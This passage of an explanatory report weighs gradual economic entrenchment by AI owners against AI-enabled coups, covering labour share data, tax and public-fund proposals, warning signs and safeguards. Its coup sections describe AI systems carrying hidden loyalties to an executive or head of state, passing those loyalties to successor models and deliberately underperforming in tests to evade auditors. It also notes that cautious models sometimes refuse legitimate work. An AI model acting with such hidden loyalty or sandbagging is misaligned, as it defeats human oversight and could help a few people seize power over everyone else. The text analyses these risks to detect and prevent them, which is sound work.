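People also had power through their work, which they would lose in the scenario. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. A company run by AI would have no staff to object. Towns could refuse data centres because companies still needed land and electricity from places where people lived, but that power would weaken once enough data centres existed.

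Future owners could also spend far more. An industry with annual profits of $1 trillion could spend 1% of them, or $10 billion, on politics, which is nearly 140 times what all the AI-focused super PACs spent in this election. That wouldn't buy 140 times the influence, because voters get tired of ads. The cryptocurrency industry took credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, then spent $64 million trying to keep him out of the Senate in 2026 and failed. But industries can learn from such failures, and their ads don't have to mention the policy they care about. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

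### What would settle the disagreement?

Optimists think votes are enough to protect people, and pessimists think people also need the power to strike. The experience of pensioners and Alaskans can't settle this, because both groups live among people who work. A better test would be a region where AI had ended most jobs but residents still voted in national elections. If the national government kept paying for the region's schools and hospitals for a couple of decades, the optimists would have a much stronger case. If it let them decay while jobs elsewhere survived, people in the rest of the country should worry.

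The two sides also disagree about whether owners would act together. Owners funded opposing campaigns in 2026, so those elections didn't test what a united industry can do. A vote on a large tax that every leading AI company opposed would be a better test, especially if a clear majority of the public supported the tax. If it failed in several congresses controlled by different parties, Gilens and Page's conclusion would be much more convincing.

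Researchers could test the effect of biased AI directly by repeating Velez and colleagues' experiment over several years with people who get most of their news from one assistant. They could also give legislators' advisers economic forecasts from models with different hidden biases and compare the advisers' recommendations. The second experiment would be cheaper, and probably more useful, because a company needs to mislead far fewer people to influence a government through advisers.

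Governments can find out how easily AI income would escape a tax by introducing one at a low rate and then raising it. In the earlier formula, if m is 1, going from 10% to 20% would drive away about a ninth of the AI income left in the country, and voters could go on raising the rate. If m is 4, the same increase would drive away two-thirds of it, and the tax would bring in less money than it did at 10%.

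## How do its warning signs differ from those of a sudden seizure?

An elite that becomes entrenched lawfully leaves a long public record in wage statistics, tax receipts and legislative votes, while people planning a coup try to leave no record. Anyone watching for one of these dangers could easily miss the other, and researchers disagree about which is more likely.

### How AI could help someone seize power

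Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any in mature democracies. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar attribute this mainly to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that their colleagues will be loyal too. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this protection. The paper argues that three developments would make that especially dangerous.

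One warning sign of a sudden seizure is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A soldier can refuse an illegal order, but a military robot might obey it if its makers trained it to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first. Heads of state could ask for such obedience without seeming sinister, since they often formally command the armed forces.

Another is hidden loyalty, where an AI system seems to serve the institution that uses it but serves someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built it. If the company's AI systems did most of the work of developing the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on without any employee knowing.

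The third is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have far better AI than everyone else for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons research. They could also use it to hide loyalties from auditors with weaker AI, so each of these developments makes the others more dangerous.

All of this requires AI much more capable than any that existed in April 2025. Loyal systems would also give a leader little power until governments and armies relied on them. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that a company would struggle to keep a hidden loyalty secret, because somebody could invent a better test five years later and run it on an old copy of the model. Armies will probably use hundreds of different AI systems, and they already look for sabotage by foreign spies. A head of state has less to fear from discovery, because he can openly demand obedient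 systems and claim the right to do so.

### The two scenarios side by side

| | Gradual entrenchment | Sudden seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Owners may want only profit | Somebody decides to take control |
| Speed | Years or decades | Hours to months for the decisive step |
| Legality | Mostly or entirely legal | Illegal or plainly illegitimate at the decisive step |
| Secrecy | Little needed | Essential for a company, less so for a head of state |
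| People involved | Thousands of investors, managers and officials | A handful, perhaps only one |
| Need for a lead in AI | None, since firms with similar AI can all replace workers | Large for a company, possibly none for a head of state |
| Reversibility | Possible for years, but harder as dependence grows | Very hard once loyal machines do the work of soldiers and officials |

Some real cases fall between a sudden seizure and gradual entrenchment. Davidson's best example of an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power, is Venezuela. Most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020, but they would struggle to name the day it stopped being a democracy. Such a coup is as deliberate as a military one, but it can take years and happen in public view.

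The last row is the most speculative. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that earlier dictatorships fell partly because rival countries conquered or outperformed them, which couldn't happen to a regime with no rivals left. She is sceptical of claims that any regime would last forever, but thinks ten or a hundred years would be bad enough.

### Why takeoff speed matters so much

Much of the disagreement about which danger is more likely comes from different expectations about takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and about whether one developer will get far ahead of the rest.

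Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If the ability of AI systems doubles every year, on some suitable measure, the leader's systems are about 19% better than the rival's. If it doubles every month, they are eight times better. The same lead could therefore be a minor commercial advantage or enough to overpower a government. A company would probably need the faster progress to seize a state by itself. Hadshar says that her most extreme case, in which a company secretly builds its own robot army, depends entirely on a very large intelligence explosion. Her written profile adds that if AI speeds up AI research only weakly, no developer could keep a big lead.

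Other scenarios don't need such speed. A head of state could demand loyal systems from several companies with equally good AI. Most of the economic scenarios would happen late, perhaps after a long gradual period. Hadshar also thinks biased or confusing information matters more in a slower world, because its effects take time to build. If change continued at today's pace, she would expect institutions to respond in time, but she doesn't find that pace plausible.

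This suggests that gradual entrenchment is most likely at an intermediate speed. If everything happened within two years, whoever controlled the best AI could take power before great fortunes had time to change politics. Over a century, each generation of voters would have many chances to change the tax laws.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that this difference in speed means most of the work on the gradual problem can wait. He reasons that a coup may become apparent only when it is too late to stop, whereas a gradual loss of influence gives people time to understand the problem and better AI to help them solve it. That would be right if people recognised the problem in time to act, but some of its possible signs have been visible for 25 years, and economists still disagree about what they mean.

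### How entrenchment could prepare a coup

Gradual entrenchment can also make a sudden seizure easier. Hadshar argues that as wealth becomes more concentrated, the richest people can more easily gain political influence and position themselves to seize power. Forethought similarly argues that if AI companies provided most of the state's revenue, citizens would have less power to resist a coup. By then, the government might also have legally replaced many of the officials and soldiers who could refuse an illegal order, in order to save money.

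In one of Forethought's fictional cases, a company automates its own research and then much of industry, and becomes enormously rich without breaking the law. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the company's chief executive turns to force.

This complicates the test of whether outsiders can remove, tax or overrule an elite. A company that expected to win every dispute by lobbying would have little reason to risk a coup, but it might have a strong reason if it were about to lose its fortune in court. A country could therefore seem safe for years because nobody had seriously challenged the owners, and the risk of a coup might be highest when someone first did.

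### The labour share

The labour share is the most direct measure of whether income is moving from workers to owners. In American business outside farming, it was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that this is the lowest share since records began in 1947, down from 63.9% in early 2000. Corporate profits rose by 9% in the second quarter of 2026.

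The Commerce Department's broader measure compares pay and benefits with all the income earned in the country. It fell to 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two figures count different things, so the difference between them doesn't mean that workers' share fell three points in three months.

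These numbers fit the intelligence curse, but most of the fall came before today's AI. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in November that labor's share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. So roughly seven to ten of the eleven percentage points lost since 2000 were probably lost before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Economists have blamed the fall on foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of a few large companies.

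AI may explain some of the latest drop of 0.9 points in a single quarter. Even if it does, the cause could be record profits from selling chips and computing to AI developers, whose products haven't yet replaced many workers. A fall to 40% within a few years would be much harder to explain without automation.

The labour share could also be falsely reassuring. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that manual work might become more valuable for a while if AI took over office work before robots could do manual jobs. Electricians' pay could then rise fast enough to keep the labour share steady while office workers lost bargaining power. She sees some hope in such a period, because manual workers could use their extra leverage to demand stronger institutions before they lost it too.

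### Entry-level hiring

If Drago and Laine are right about how firms automate, we should expect companies to stop hiring junior staff before they dismiss many people. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones (16% in a November 2025 revision). Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and the losses were concentrated where people mostly used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

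Critics pointed out that interest rates had risen sharply in 2022 and that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues allowed for shocks to individual firms, so a slump that hit everyone at a firm equally can't explain their result. But a firm that is short of money may cut junior programmers first, whether or not it uses AI.

Other researchers have found much less disruption. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab reported that the mix of American occupations wasn't changing much faster than in earlier periods of new technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT. In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations, though they saw tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer young people into them.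 All these findings could be right, because a hiring freeze for people in their early twenties would barely affect national totals.

The results also depend on which jobs count as exposed. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that models differ widely in their forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable to AI, and suggests that this may be why public opinion is unsettled. Many people fear for their own jobs, yet a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall effect. Voters can therefore have all the evidence and still not agree that it is a warning.

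Even if AI caused the entire 16% fall, that would show only that AI can replace some entry-level office workers. A drop in junior hiring is probably the earliest sign of gradual entrenchment, but much more would have to change before an elite became entrenched.

### Social mobility

Drago and Laine's static society would have very little social mobility, since people without capital couldn't work their way up. The usual measures would take decades to show this. The economist Raj Chetty and his colleagues found in *The Fading American Dream* (2017) that about 90% of Americans born in 1940 earned more than their parents had, but only about half of those born in the 1980s did. Researchers can't make this comparison until children are about 30, which for babies born in 2026 would be about 2056.

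This measure could also improve as an elite became entrenched. If AI made everyone richer and the state sent out generous payments, nearly all children would have higher incomes than their parents, even if none of them could join the owners. A better measure is the chance that a child from the poorest fifth of families reaches the richest fifth. In an earlier paper, Chetty and colleagues estimated it at 8.4% for Americans born in 1971 and 9.0% for those born in 1986. So this kind of mobility hardly changed over a period in which the labour share began to fall.

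A faster sign would be whether newcomers still founded successful companies. If existing technology companies and rich families owned nearly all the large new firms of the 2030s, people could notice before their children grew up.

### Public spending and public policy

A government that no longer needed its people might spend less on them, but total social spending can be a misleading sign of this. In rich countries, public social spending is about a fifth of national income. Suppose it starts at 21 out of 100, then AI triples national income to 300 and the government doubles social spending to 42. People receive twice as much, but the spending has fallen to 14% of national income. Total spending could also rise after the government had stopped investing in people's abilities, for example if it closed schools while unemployment payments grew.

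Spending on schools and training is therefore more informative than total spending, though a government may close schools simply because the birth rate is low. Cutting spending per pupil while revenue was growing quickly would be harder to justify. Payments to adults are less informative, because a government can use them to keep voters quiet and later stop them.

It takes even longer to see whether governments still respond to voters, because researchers must wait years to see which proposals become law. Until then, people can only judge by how close governments and companies appear to be. A Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts found that one of their main worries was that AI laboratories would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral joined world leaders at the Group of Seven summit. That would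 fit the experts' fears, but ministers also have good reasons to talk to the companies they regulate, and in the same month the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models.

### Where the state gets its money

Drago and Laine suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' budgets look more like those of Norway and Saudi Arabia than like the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In the average OECD member, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022.

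The test uses figures that governments publish every year and that bear directly on whether a state still depends on its people's work. But it isn't clear what level is dangerous, since voters still control the government in Norway, where the figure is 30%. Hadshar isn't sure whether strong institutions protected Norway or whether 30% is simply much less dangerous than the roughly 70% she gives for the Gulf states and 90% for Equatorial Guinea. A democracy could safely pass 70% only if the first explanation is right.

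Heavy reliance on corporation tax could be a misleading warning sign in Ireland today. The tax brought in more than a quarter of the country's tax revenue in 2024, excluding social-insurance contributions and Apple's back payment, yet Ireland still has good schools and free elections. However, its long fight against collecting that payment suggests the warning would have some basis.

The test could also miss a real problem if AI companies avoided tax. In this invented example, national income is always 100, and the state taxes only wages and company profits.

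| | Before AI | AI firms pay the old rate | AI firms avoid tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Company profits | 12 | 32 | 32 |
| Tax on wages, at 30% | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Tax on profits | 2.4 (at 20%) | 6.4 (at 20%) | 1.6 (at 5%) |
| Total revenue | 20.4 | 18.4 | 13.6 |
| Companies' part of revenue | 12% | 35% | 12% |

In the last column, profits have nearly tripled and the state has lost a third of its revenue, but the test shows no change. The government still gets 88% of its money from wages, so it has a financial reason to educate workers and the intelligence curse hasn't begun. Yet if it tried to tax the owners and failed, they would already be partly entrenched. Drago and Laine's test would miss this because it measures how much a state depends on AI companies, not how well it can control them.

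Something similar has already happened on a small scale. According to the Congressional Budget Office, American corporate income tax fell from $530 billion in the 2024 budget year to $452 billion in 2025, or from about 11% of federal revenue to less than 9%. One reason was a new law that let companies deduct the full cost of equipment and research immediately, a large benefit to companies buying chips. By Drago and Laine's test, the United States moved away from the danger while its AI industry was growing quickly.

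AI money can also reach the treasury without being recorded as AI revenue. When employees of an AI company sell their shares, the government records the tax as personal income tax. If the state pays an unemployed woman $20,000 out of AI revenue and she pays $2,000 of it back in sales tax, the $2,000 appears in the accounts as a citizen's contribution to the state. Governments can also own shares in companies, as the United States has since taking about a tenth of the chip maker Intel in August 2025.

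A more useful question would be how much revenue a government would lose, directly and indirectly, if the country's ten largest AI companies left. A finance ministry could estimate this, but it would have to trace the money through wages, dividends and public payments, ideally without relying on those companies' software.

### What a coup would look like beforehand

The preconditions of a coup are easier to observe than the plan. One is a wide gap between the models that companies use internally and those the public can buy. Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* to report that the gap is already wide at Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders saw some evidence of it when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Staff and other researchers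 are debating whether the companies should keep future models entirely to themselves.

That would be exclusive access. A responsible company would hold back models this hard to control, but a company preparing a coup would hold them back too and could give the same explanation. The difficulty of controlling the models is also some protection against a coup, because a leader would be foolish to stage one with systems that might act against him. If researchers solved that problem while the gap remained, AI would be safer in most ways, but the risk of a coup would increase.

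Outsiders may not know how wide the gap is. Forethought noted in April 2025 that no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and warned that a secretly loyal model could deliberately perform badly in tests. Hadshar expects it to be hard to find out who has the best models, who has the most computing power and what deals the powerful are making in private. Since January 2026, a Californian law has required large developers to send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal models. These summaries are mostly confidential, and the law doesn't mention coups.

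Other signs concern who gives the orders. It would be worrying if one official could command a large part of an automated army, if the armed forces bought all their AI from one supplier, or if a chief executive could use the strongest models without anybody checking how they used them. Slow military procurement isn't much comfort. Hadshar worries that armies will adopt AI very slowly at first and then very fast in a crisis, without having learned how to vet it.

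A head of state attempting a coup is easier to watch than a company because he has to dismiss judges, replace officials and argue in public that the army's machines should obey him. But his supporters will call each step legitimate, so the early signs of an executive coup can be as ambiguous as those of entrenchment.

### How much each sign should change our minds

A sign is strong evidence only if it is much more likely to appear when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a country is heading for entrenchment. Everyone can see a record-low labour share, but it might appear in 90% of countries heading for entrenchment and 60% of those that aren't, since the share can fall for many other reasons. Seeing one should therefore raise our estimate only from 10% to about 14%.

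Several such signs together would be stronger evidence. If five of them were all this informative and independent of one another, they would raise the estimate to about 46%. But they aren't independent. A recession, for example, could reduce both junior hiring and school budgets. Each new record will probably seem only slightly worse than the last, so people could make better use of these signs by agreeing in advance on what would alarm them, such as a labour share below 40% and falling school spending in a country whose revenue was growing.

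The difficulty with a hidden loyalty is finding it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a company has put one into its models, and that auditors would find it 5% of the time but wrongly report one in only 1 of every 10,000 honest models. If they report one, the chance that it is real rises from 1% to about 83%. If they find nothing, the chance that one exists falls only to 0.95%, so even years of clean audits from such weak auditors should provide very little reassurance.

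Better auditing would help a great deal in detecting hidden loyalties. If auditors could find 80% of them, a clean result would reduce the chance of one from 1% to about 0.2%. More accurate wage statistics would do much less to reveal entrenchment, because people already know that the labour share has fallen but disagree about why.

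## When and how could the process be stopped?

Most remedies stop working long before the warning signs become clear. A union can demand shares in an AI company only until AI replaces its members, because after that they can no longer shut the company down. A government can tax the owners for somewhat longer, until it depends on them too heavily to risk a dispute. After that, everyone else has to rely on the owners' goodwill. Safeguards against a sudden seizure of power must be in place before AI becomes good enough to help with one.

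### While people still earn wages

Drago and Laine want to use this period to avert catastrophes, spread AI widely and strengthen democracy. They start with catastrophes because they expect a disaster caused by AI, such as an engineered pandemic, to make governments put all advanced AI under one authority. They doubt that such an authority would ever give its power back, so they want to prevent the disasters that would lead governments to create it.

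The main proposal is for crash programmes to build defences, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, through which the United States paid for covid vaccines in 2020 before anyone knew which would work. Companies that make DNA to order would have to check their customers and screen their orders. Cities would test sewage for fast-spreading germs, and ventilation systems would kill germs with ultraviolet light. AI could rewrite the old, badly maintained software that controls power grids. A legislature could fund all this through an ordinary budget, and most of it would be worth having even if AI never concentrated power. But these defences would remove only one excuse for centralising AI, and one bad enough failure could bring it back.

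The second part of the programme aims to keep people useful. Drago and Laine want developers to build tools that help a worker instead of agents that do the whole job. They suggest displays that let a person and an AI exchange information faster, and models that a small business can train on its own records without giving those records to a large AI company. Free models also help by pushing down the price of AI. If an AI that can do a skilled job costs $20,000 a year, an employer can afford to replace an employee with one, but the employee may not be able to afford one to start a rival firm.

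Tools that make people more productive could preserve workers' bargaining power without a new law, but only if employers prefer them to full automation. Suppose AI alone does work worth $100,000 a year, and adding a skilled person raises that to $180,000. The person adds $80,000, so an employer gains by paying them $60,000. Then a better model does $150,000 of work alone, or $190,000 with the person. The person now adds only $40,000 and must take a pay cut or leave. Workers keep their bargaining power only while the output of people working with AI grows as fast as the output of AI alone.

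Drago and Laine accept that this can't last forever, but in April 2025 they thought it had at least a few years left. AI's rapid progress on the Remote Labor Index suggests there may be less time than they hoped.

In the longer run, they imagine that everyone will have an AI agent that knows their judgement and tastes and earns money for them. But agents running on the same few models would compete until they earned little more than the cost of their computing, like the plumbing robots under Laine's fictional PROSPER Act. An agent could earn more if its owner knew something valuable that other people didn't, but most people probably have no such knowledge.

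They would also ban AI systems from owning assets and from serving as executives or directors. The ban would have almost no downside now, because hardly any company wants AI systems to do either. It would give some protection against gradual disempowerment, but human owners could keep all the official positions, let AI make the decisions and still become entrenched.

The third part is campaign finance reform, stronger laws against corruption, and faster courts and legislatures. The US Justice Department, for example, sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge didn't decide on remedies until September 2025. Drago and Laine also want AI that works out which companies lobbied for a bill and what they probably changed in it. Anyone could build that, but only legislators can change the election rules, and they won under the current ones. The Supreme Court has also protected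 unlimited independent political spending since 2010, so a firm cap on super PACs would need a constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Court.

Workers can also bargain directly. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI. But their contract lasted three years, and a union can't negotiate the next one if AI has replaced its members. A union that expects this would do better to ask for shares in the company, which its members would still own after losing their jobs.

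### While AI income can still be taxed or shared

Public ownership of AI companies became a serious proposal in the United States in June 2026, with support from both left and right. President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which he called "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund, while Anthropic stayed out (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*). The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for taking one in OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).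 If OpenAI is valued at $850 billion, that stake would be worth a one-time sum of about $125 per American.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill on 18 June that would give the public half of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax paid in shares (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The bill would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, and Sanders expects the resulting fund to pay every American about $1,000 a year (Fortune, 2026). In one survey, 69% of respondents supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*).

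A more modest fund might own 10% of the companies, which Sanders's figures imply are worth $14 trillion in total. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, as he assumes, and shared the money equally among 340 million people, each person would receive about $206 a year.

| Value of the AI companies | Fund owns 10% | Fund owns 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $14 trillion (today) | $206 a year each | $1,029 a year each |
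| $140 trillion (ten times as much) | $2,059 a year each | $10,294 a year each |

A 10% stake would pay for a week's groceries now, and nobody could live on it even if the companies became ten times more valuable. The assumed 5% is also generous, because most large technology companies pay dividends of about 1% of their share price or less, which would cut the first figure to about $41. The fund could sell shares to make up the difference, but selling 5% of them every year would halve its stake in less than 14 years.

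Congress and the president would have to agree to the Sanders bill, and the companies would certainly challenge it in court. Its main drawback, though harder to see, is that investors who have lost half their shares to a one-time tax may not believe it will happen only once, and might put their next company in another country. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that technology companies are too different from the industries behind the Norwegian and Alaskan funds. One important difference is that researchers, unlike oil, can move to another country.

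Countries without leading AI companies can't tax those companies' shares. In August 2026 the British MP Liam Byrne proposed a different kind of fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026). His National AI Dividend Fund would help build AI infrastructure and share the resulting wealth. Britain would have to put in money first, but investors would have much less reason to leave than under a tax on shares. Most countries would need something like this, since few could force OpenAI to give them anything.

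Governments could tax AI income or computing without settling who should own AI. In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that the government could take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue each time someone uses a model. If that revenue came to $1 trillion a year, the tax would raise $30 billion, or $88 per American. Governments could also tax chips or the electricity they use, which are easier to count than profits, though companies could still move them elsewhere. Trammell and Patel think that only a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated across countries, could stop inequality from becoming extreme. Such agreements are hard to maintain. About 140 countries and territories backed a minimum corporate tax of 15% in 2021, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules.

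These taxes could eventually fund a basic income. Paying 250 million adults $1,000 a month would cost $3 trillion a year, more than half of what the American government collected in 2025. A 30% tax on AI income of $10 trillion would cover it, so a basic income could become affordable at about the time people needed it. But by then the government would rely on AI's owners for a large part of its budget.

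Drago and Laine therefore suggest that constitutions could require governments to meet basic needs. South Africa's constitution already gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing, as far as the state can afford it. In 2000 Irene Grootboom, who lived in a shack, won a case establishing that the government had neglected this duty. She died in 2008, still without a proper house. The government failed her even though it needed votes, and people would be most tempted to rely on such a guarantee under a government that didn't. Adding such a guarantee to the US constitution would also need the support of three-quarters of the states, which is likely only while the public is strong enough to demand it.

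### Would the money give people any control?

A dividend makes people richer but doesn't let them remove, tax or overrule anyone. Alaska's legislature has cut the payment from the state's oil fund despite voters' opposition. Someone who owns 10% of an AI company can't dismiss its chief executive, and if the founders hold shares with extra votes, even someone who owns half might not be able to.

Dividends could make an elite harder to challenge. Suppose economists expect that breaking up the AI companies would cut their payouts by a fifth. A voter who receives $206 a year would lose $41 and might not care, but one who receives $10,294 would lose over $2,000. A more generous fund therefore gives citizens more reason to vote with the owners. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, similarly argues that the state would have an incentive to prevent companies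 it partly owned from failing. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want public stakes as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit.

The Sanders bill addresses control by giving voting shares to a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* describes the problem in its title. If a president could dismiss the commissioners at will, one person would control half the votes in every large American AI company. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of public stakes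 overlook their civic benefits. They may be right, but those benefits depend on who casts the votes.

A safer design would separate dividends from voting rights. Everyone could receive the same dividend, while different bodies, such as state pension funds, universities and citizens chosen by lot, each voted part of the shares. The shares would have to be impossible to sell. In the early 1990s Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, but many people needed cash and sold theirs cheaply, and a few buyers became very rich. Spreading out the votes would make the fund slower to act against a bad executive but harder for a president to capture.

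Giving people income without control wouldn't prevent entrenchment, although it would make living under it much more comfortable. A public fund is still worth having if people get the money early, because someone with savings and a secure income can afford to spend months on politics, which an unemployed person worried about rent often can't.

### After the state stops needing its citizens

If citizens no longer have anything the owners need, their treatment depends on the owners' character. Sharing their wealth would cost such rich people very little, and many of them would probably want to do it. But their heirs may have different values, and nobody could force them to share.

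Rivalry within the elite might help a little. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives roughly doubled the British electorate, partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. But Disraeli wanted new voters because votes decided who governed. If the strength of each faction's robot army settled disputes within the elite, no faction would gain much from public support.

An elite could also try to bind itself while it still had reason to, as China's ruling party does in Laine's scenario when it guarantees a minimum population. A written promise would work only if some body enforced it. Drago and Laine suggest that AI could enforce contracts automatically, so an AI system might make the monthly payments and refuse orders to stop. But anyone who could retrain that system could break the promise, so several independent groups would need a veto over any change to it.

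A better commitment would let citizens keep something the owners need. For example, a town could lease land to a data centre for ten years at a time instead of selling it, and residents could vote on each renewal. This would give them some leverage even if none of them had a job. But residents would have to arrange this while companies still need their land, and companies can look for another town that will sell.

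### Does the window close in 2027?

In one simulation posted online, the last date for effective action is around 2027. In the model, leading AI companies gain power as their technology improves and replaces workers. The public notices about a year and a half after unemployment becomes visible, and laws follow two and a half years later. Lobbying then cancels part of the laws' effect. In every scenario, less than 8% of a law's full strength remains by the time the companies hold 60% of all power.

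This result depends heavily on how effective the model assumes lobbying to be, and lobbying can't realistically grow at the assumed rate for long. The simulation's evidence includes OpenAI's lobbying budget, which grew about sevenfold in one year to $1.76 million in 2024. At that rate it would exceed $20 billion in 2029, several times what everyone now spends on lobbying the federal government. The model also treats the companies as largely united, although their owners paid for opposing campaigns in the 2026 midterms, and it uses a figure, 60% of power, that nobody knows how to measure.

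The date of 2027 is even less certain than the rest. The companies reach the 60% threshold in 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how fast AI replaces workers. Subtracting the four-year delay gives 2027, 2034 or 2037. Delays can also be much shorter. In March 2020 Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion two weeks after the president declared an emergency. The package was temporary help rather than a transfer of ownership, but it shows that legislators can act quickly when they fear unemployment.

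One worrying argument presented with the simulation doesn't depend on its numbers. People may realise what is happening only when they lose their jobs, and with them their power to strike. This would be very serious if everyone lost their jobs at once. If office workers lost theirs first, nurses, electricians and soldiers would be warned while they still had some leverage, which they could use if they took the office workers' side.

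### Safeguards against a sudden seizure

Forethought recommends rules for what AI may do, technical checks on those rules, and arrangements that keep several groups powerful enough to object. The rules would go into government contracts and the documents developers train their models to follow. AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help anyone plant a hidden loyalty or bypass a company's security. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and armies should use AI from several suppliers.

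AI companies can adopt many of these rules without waiting for a law. But cautious models will sometimes refuse legitimate work, and requiring several signatures will slow orders in a war. A determined leader could also remove the rules before seizing power. Forethought accepts this but thinks that many people would consider seizing power only if they had an easy opportunity. That seems right about an executive who gains great power without planning to, but less so about a president who has already begun to dismiss judges.

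To find hidden loyalties, auditors would need access to the model's internal workings, its training data, and the code that produced both. Forethought also wants different teams to control different stages of development, even after AI could do it all. A company can record a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as training ends and store copies in several places, so that any later tampering can be detected. These measures slow research, and companies dislike showing outsiders their most valuable secrets. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A safety audit needn't include a search for hidden loyalties, so a lot depends on what the government tells the auditors to look for.

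Sharing access is meant to stop a few people from having far better AI than everyone else. Forethought would give different groups access to different abilities. Most people could use AI that gives strategic advice. AI that is good at hacking would go first to the people who defend important systems, and several government bodies would oversee AI that designs weapons. Employees and auditors would both have access to AI that does AI research, so that nobody could use it to hide an AI's loyalties from them.

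These safeguards would do much less to prevent gradual entrenchment. An AI that always obeys the law will still write a thousand letters to Congress against a tax on its owner, because such letters are legal. Forethought itself points out that some uses of AI that could lead to a coup look just like ordinary lobbying.

### What the bills before Congress would do

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have these models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. For any of the bills to become law, Congress would have to pass it and President Trump would have to sign it, unless two-thirds of both houses overrode his veto.

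| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect on a sudden seizure | Likely effect on gradual entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards | Some, if evaluators look for hidden loyalties | Very little |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Some, but mainly for models a company wants to release | Little, and licences could protect large companies |
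| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal use too | The most, since it covers models the public never sees | Some, if the regulator slows AI and people keep their jobs longer |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's AI improves and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. If the regulator used that power, people would have more time to bargain, although that doesn't seem to be the bill's purpose. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, but that provision doesn't address people who deliberately use AI to seize power.

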